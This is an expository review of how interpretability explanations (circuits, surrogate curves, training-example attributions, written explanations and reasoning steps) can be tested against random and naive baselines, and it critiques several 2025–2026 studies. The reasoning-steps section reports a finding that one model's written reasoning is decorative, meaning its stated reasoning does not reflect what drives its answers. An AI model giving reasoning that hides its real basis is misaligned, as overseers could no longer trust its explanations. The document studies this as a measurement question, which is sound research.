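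Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a sequence of tokens, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token mostly worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Finding different circuits for the same task may be harmless in some cases and serious in others, and a tester has to check by trying each circuit on the other circuits' inputs.

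### Replies to the argument

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues respond to several objections, including that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. They argue that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.

Méloux and colleagues don't deny the realist view that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can identify it. But finding that algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. Some people would choose the simplest explanation, which sometimes works, but simplicity can't be used to choose between A and B.

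Another proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a model's behaviour, without making causal claims. Méloux and colleagues accept this for claims about what a model outputs but reject it for claims that a component carries out a certain step, because testing such a claim requires changing the component.

A pragmatist would reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues largely agree, but want measures of usefulness to come with baselines and error estimates too. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.

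But usefulness does not solve the problem of rival explanations. In the two-node network, the explanation "A only" predicts every output correctly, so it is useful for prediction. An engineer who relied on it to switch the behaviour off would remove A, and the network would still output X because B is still there.

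## How is the test adapted to surrogate models, examples, circuits and written explanations?

For a ranking of words, a random explanation is a shuffled ranking. It is less obvious what a random decision tree, training example or sentence should be. Dembinsky and colleagues think the significance check could in principle be extended to these kinds of explanation, with some reformulation.

### Surrogate models and feature-effect curves

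The obvious test statistic for a white-box surrogate, such as a decision tree, is how often it agrees with the model. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 studies that measure this, but high agreement can be easy to achieve. If a loan model refuses 90 per cent of applicants, a tree that refuses everyone agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Refusing a random 90 per cent of applicants gives only 82 per cent agreement, so the naive baseline is harder to beat than the random one.

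In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned four kinds of explanation into surrogates. A partial dependence plot (PDP) is a curve showing the model's average prediction when every case gets the same value of one feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) produce a similar curve by adding up the effects of small changes in the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values. SHAP and LIME score each feature in individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases into 20 bins by each feature's value and averaged the scores in each bin to get a curve.

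To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's contribution off its curve and added the contributions to the model's average output. If a loan model's average output is 0.30, and an applicant's late payments add 0.25 and salary subtracts 0.10, the surrogate predicts 0.45. They compared these predictions with the model's real outputs using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

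They made two null versions of each curve. One keeps the curve's heights but assigns them to the feature's values in random order. The other replaces the heights with random noise of the same spread. These are the average R² scores for 13 real datasets and four kinds of model:

| Method | Real curves | Shuffled curves | Random curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
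| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

All four methods clearly beat their null versions, but so would a set of flat lines, with a score of 0. Null curves score below 0 because their predictions vary in ways unrelated to the model, and steeper curves score worse. Selbæk and Hammer point out that LIME's null versions did least badly because its curves are flatter. The gap between the real and null scores is therefore a poor measure of quality.

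A naive baseline was much harder to beat. Selbæk and Hammer built it without an explanation method, by averaging the model's predictions in each bin. Adding up the resulting curves would count the same effects several times, so they fitted a multiplier to every curve in this comparison. The naive curves scored 0.781, against 0.823 for SHAP, 0.806 for ALE, 0.805 for PDP and 0.762 for LIME. SHAP's and PDP's leads were statistically significant, but ALE's was not (p = 0.08). LIME scored below the naive baseline, so Selbæk and Hammer are wrong to write that the baseline "loses to every explanation method".

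Without multipliers, SHAP beat ALE by 0.085 and PDP by 0.096. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, with each dataset counted as one observation. ALE and PDP did not differ significantly, and LIME was significantly worse than the other three.

This ranking depends on whether the features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible surrogate of this form. On five artificial datasets with independent features, PDP beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP beat PDP in 12 of 13 cases. PDP runs the model on combinations of values that rarely occur together, which can make its curves too steep or too flat. Fitted multipliers correct much of this, cutting SHAP's lead from 0.096 to 0.018.

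Researchers can also use null curves to check a test statistic. Selbæk and Hammer counted how often each of six measures scored the real curves better than the shuffled ones. Their own R² did so in 99.5 per cent of cases, and faithfulness correlation, which compares the total attribution of random sets of features with the effect of replacing them, did so in 99.8 per cent. Infidelity scored the real curves better in only 34.7 per cent of cases, so a tester relying on it would usually have concluded that the shuffled curves were better. Two measures of how concentrated an explanation is did even worse, at 28 and 29 per cent.

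### Training examples

Some explanations list the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The random baseline is a list of the same length drawn at random from the training data. The tester can remove the listed examples, retrain the model and measure how far the prediction moves. Comparing an explanation with 19 random lists takes 20 retrainings, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

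Finding the influential examples by the same method would require retraining the model once for every training example, which is usually infeasible, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). Influence functions instead estimate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight in training.

The random lists should resemble the real one. If a network classifies photographs into 1,000 categories, a random list of 50 photographs will usually contain no zebras, so removing any 50 zebra photographs would probably change a "zebra" prediction more than removing the random list. A fairer random baseline draws only from zebra photographs, and a naive rule would choose the ones that look most like the photograph being explained.

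Retraining on the same examples also changes predictions, because training is partly random. Suppose a photograph's zebra score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and removing the listed examples lowers it by 0.02. Comparing one run with the examples to one run without them gives a standard error of about 0.042, which is too large to detect the 0.02 drop. With 36 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.007.

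Influence scores have the same problem. *f-INE* (2025) found that the scores from three common methods varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. It therefore defines influence through a hypothesis test that compares the distributions with and without the example in the training data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) likewise defines an example's influence by how much its removal changes the distribution of trained models.

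The tester can also remove many random groups of training examples, retrain the model after each removal, and check whether the influence scores predict which removals change a prediction most, rather than testing one list at a time. Shuffling the scores among the training examples gives the null distribution. The tester can reuse the retrained models for every prediction and attribution method.

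A method could pass this test and still predict the effects poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models correlated only weakly with the effects of removing or reweighting examples. With enough removals, even weakly correlated estimates would do significantly better than shuffled scores. The choice of intervention operator also matters here, and the paper compares deleting the chosen examples, giving them more weight and rewriting them.

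Other example explanations are altered inputs, such as a changed loan application. Dembinsky and colleagues list 18 studies that check whether such changes alter the model's decision. Random changes of the same size would usually fail this check, but they are a weak baseline because the explanation method searched for changes that work. A fairer baseline would try random changes until one succeeds. The tester could then compare how large a change each search needed.

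### Circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed five tests for circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their work as the closest existing version of the tests it recommends. Shi and colleagues treat a language model as a network of connected components, and a circuit as a subset of the connections. To run a circuit alone, they replace the signals on all other connections with zeros or with signals from an altered prompt.

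One of their tasks uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The altered prompt has 1901 instead of 1973, so its signals carry no information about the 73. Three other circuits came from earlier studies of language models:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing a second "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared.
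- The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a piece of code.

Shi and colleagues also tested two circuits in networks built to run a known program, so the right answer was certain.

To make a random circuit, they traced random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough connections. They then measured how closely each circuit's scores on the task matched the full model's. The null hypothesis was that the real circuit beats fewer than 90 per cent of random ones on this measure. This is a stricter test than asking whether it beats a typical random circuit. With 100 random circuits, the real one has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 0.05 level.

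Random circuits of the same size are easy to beat, because most of them will lack some essential connection. Shi and colleagues therefore made the random circuits larger. A larger random circuit is more likely to contain the whole real circuit, and it should then do about as well. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits still did significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat those containing 30 per cent.

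They also tested whether removing each circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random ones came only from the rest of the model. But because those random circuits couldn't overlap with the one being tested, even a randomly chosen circuit would pass if it happened to include a vital connection. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed.

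The result of removing a circuit also depended on what replaced its signals. When Shi and colleagues used signals from altered prompts, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This may be because replacing every signal gives the model's normal response to the altered prompt, while replacing only some of them gives an incoherent mixture. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead.

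Their other three tests compare the circuit with an ideal instead of with random circuits:

| Circuit | Does it perform like the full model? | Does removing it leave nothing relevant behind? | Is every connection necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits of known programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | No | No | Yes |
| Indirect object | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | No | No | No |

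Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it seems, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit therefore passes if there is too little data to reveal a flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often two of the tests miss a flaw.

To test whether every connection in a circuit is necessary, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed that it was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of its connections. A connection in the real circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than this random baseline. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little loss. So although these two circuits are far better than random ones, they are much larger than they need to be.

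Later studies show that the choice of random circuits can distort the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* measured how often two reasonable analyses of the same behaviour disagreed about which parts of the model were responsible. They disagreed in 73 per cent of comparisons for real circuits and 68 per cent for random ones with the same mix of sizes, so the real circuits seemed less stable. But every random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touched all 156 of the model's components, so comparisons between these circuits never showed any disagreement. When the study compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate was 27 per cent for real circuits and 42 per cent for random ones.

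*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) shows the effect of using too few random draws. The study divided 2,000 examples into four groups according to its theory, looked for attention heads that were active together in each group, and kept the best of the four scores, 0.191. It treated ten random divisions the same way and got scores between 0.036 and 0.151. It was right to keep the best of four scores for these too, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. The paper reports a 0.00 chance of a random score as high as 0.191, but with only ten draws the Monte Carlo formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of circuits for copying sequences, all six tests involving random baselines were significant after correction for multiple tests.

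### Written explanations

A random sentence is too weak a baseline for a written explanation. Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant because of late payments, and a person or another language model has to predict its decision from the explanation alone.

| Explanation | Can the reader predict the refusal? | Can the reader predict the decision without the late payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence: "Whales are mammals." | No | No |
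| Generic: "We refused you because you did not meet our criteria." | Yes | No |
| Another applicant's: "We refused you because your savings are too low." | Yes | No, the reader would wrongly expect another refusal |
| Real: "We refused you because you missed three payments." | Yes | Yes |

Every explanation except the random sentence reveals the decision. If the tester measures only how well readers predict that decision, the real explanation beats the random sentence but ties with the generic one. The test is more informative if the tester asks readers about a changed application. Hase and Potts use a similar idea in training. Their method, described in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), rewards a model when its written reasoning helps another model predict the first model's behaviour on altered inputs.

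Another applicant's explanation is a stronger baseline than a generic one because it is as specific as the real explanation. It should come from a similar applicant who received the same decision. Otherwise, the reader may notice that it doesn't fit, for example if it mentions low savings when the applicant has plenty.

Even a written explanation that beats all of these baselines may not come from the model's reasoning. A language model that saw only the application and the refusal could guess that late payments were the reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that many plausible stories can justify the same behaviour after the fact. A tester could use such guesses as a naive baseline, since an explanation that helps the reader no more than an outsider's guess adds nothing to common sense.

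### Steps of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester can treat each sentence of this reasoning as a step and compare selected steps with random ones, much as in tests of words. Basu and Chakraborty did this for 120 combinations of ten large models, six tasks and two measures. The random comparison contradicted ERASER's raw score in 53 of them (44 per cent), and in 49 of those 53 only the raw score was favourable. They attribute the 44 per cent to comprehensiveness, although their examples also include sufficiency.

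The raw scores in the disagreements were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, so a cut-off stricter than 0.5 would have removed some of the disagreements. Ties may also explain some of the low win rates, such as the Llama model's 19 per cent on common-sense questions. If removing almost any set of steps changes the answer, selected and random sets will often get the same score, which ICE does not count as a win. The selected steps may therefore have been about as good as random ones, rather than worse.

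Removing whole steps instead of individual tokens can reverse the result. On 50 mathematical problems, one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.13 for necessity when Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed steps. With the same change, a small Qwen model's score fell from 0.48 to 0.08. They describe these results as preliminary.

Tests that keep only some of the steps can also be misled by a single sentence that gives away the answer, such as "so the total is 42". Any set that includes such a sentence will seem sufficient, even if the set was chosen at random. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looks for these shortcuts by giving the model each step alone and checking whether it reaches the same answer.

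In their later paper, Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models by removing one step at a time from their written reasoning and by presenting each step alone. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a step changed its answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and a single step produced the same answer 98.2 per cent of the time. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, the figures were 88.3 and 1.6 per cent. They conclude that o4-mini relies on its written reasoning and that GPT-5.4's is decorative.

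A comparison with random guessing casts doubt on the figures for o4-mini. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6 per cent of the time. Most likely, o4-mini often gave no usable answer when it saw a single step, and this counted as a different answer. The same problem could have inflated the 88.3 per cent figure.

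The results without any reasoning look similar. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the reviews was 79 per cent with reasoning and 3 per cent without it. Basu and Chakraborty tried three other prompts that asked for a direct answer, and accuracy was 0 per cent each time. A model that gave valid answers at random would be right about half the time, so these low scores are suspicious, although Basu and Chakraborty conclude from them that the model cannot answer correctly without reasoning. A low score is less suspicious on mathematical problems, where guesses are rarely right.

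Another objection to the figures for GPT-5.4 is that its steps may be redundant, like two words that carry the same information. Two independent routes to the answer would be enough to make each step unnecessary on its own. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a necessity of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 such routes, which they consider implausible, but they have reversed their own inequality, which gives 1,000 as the maximum.

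Shuffling the steps of a model's written reasoning gives a baseline with the same sentences and length as the original. This tests only whether the order of the steps matters, so it can miss a model's reliance on their content. For example, if a model lists three separate reasons for calling a review negative, shuffling them should make no difference, even if the model relies heavily on all three.

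Basu and Chakraborty also used shuffled reasoning to study attention in three smaller models. They measured how much attention dropped for the real reasoning and for the same sentences in random order, using 50 examples from each of five tasks. They treated a gap of at least seven percentage points between the two drops as a sign that the model processes the content of its reasoning, but they chose this cut-off from the results and report no significance test. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, had the largest single gap, at 19 points. But it and Qwen3-8B both averaged about 10 points over the five tasks, so the paper's statement that DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gaps doesn't hold for the averages. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B averaged about 3 points.
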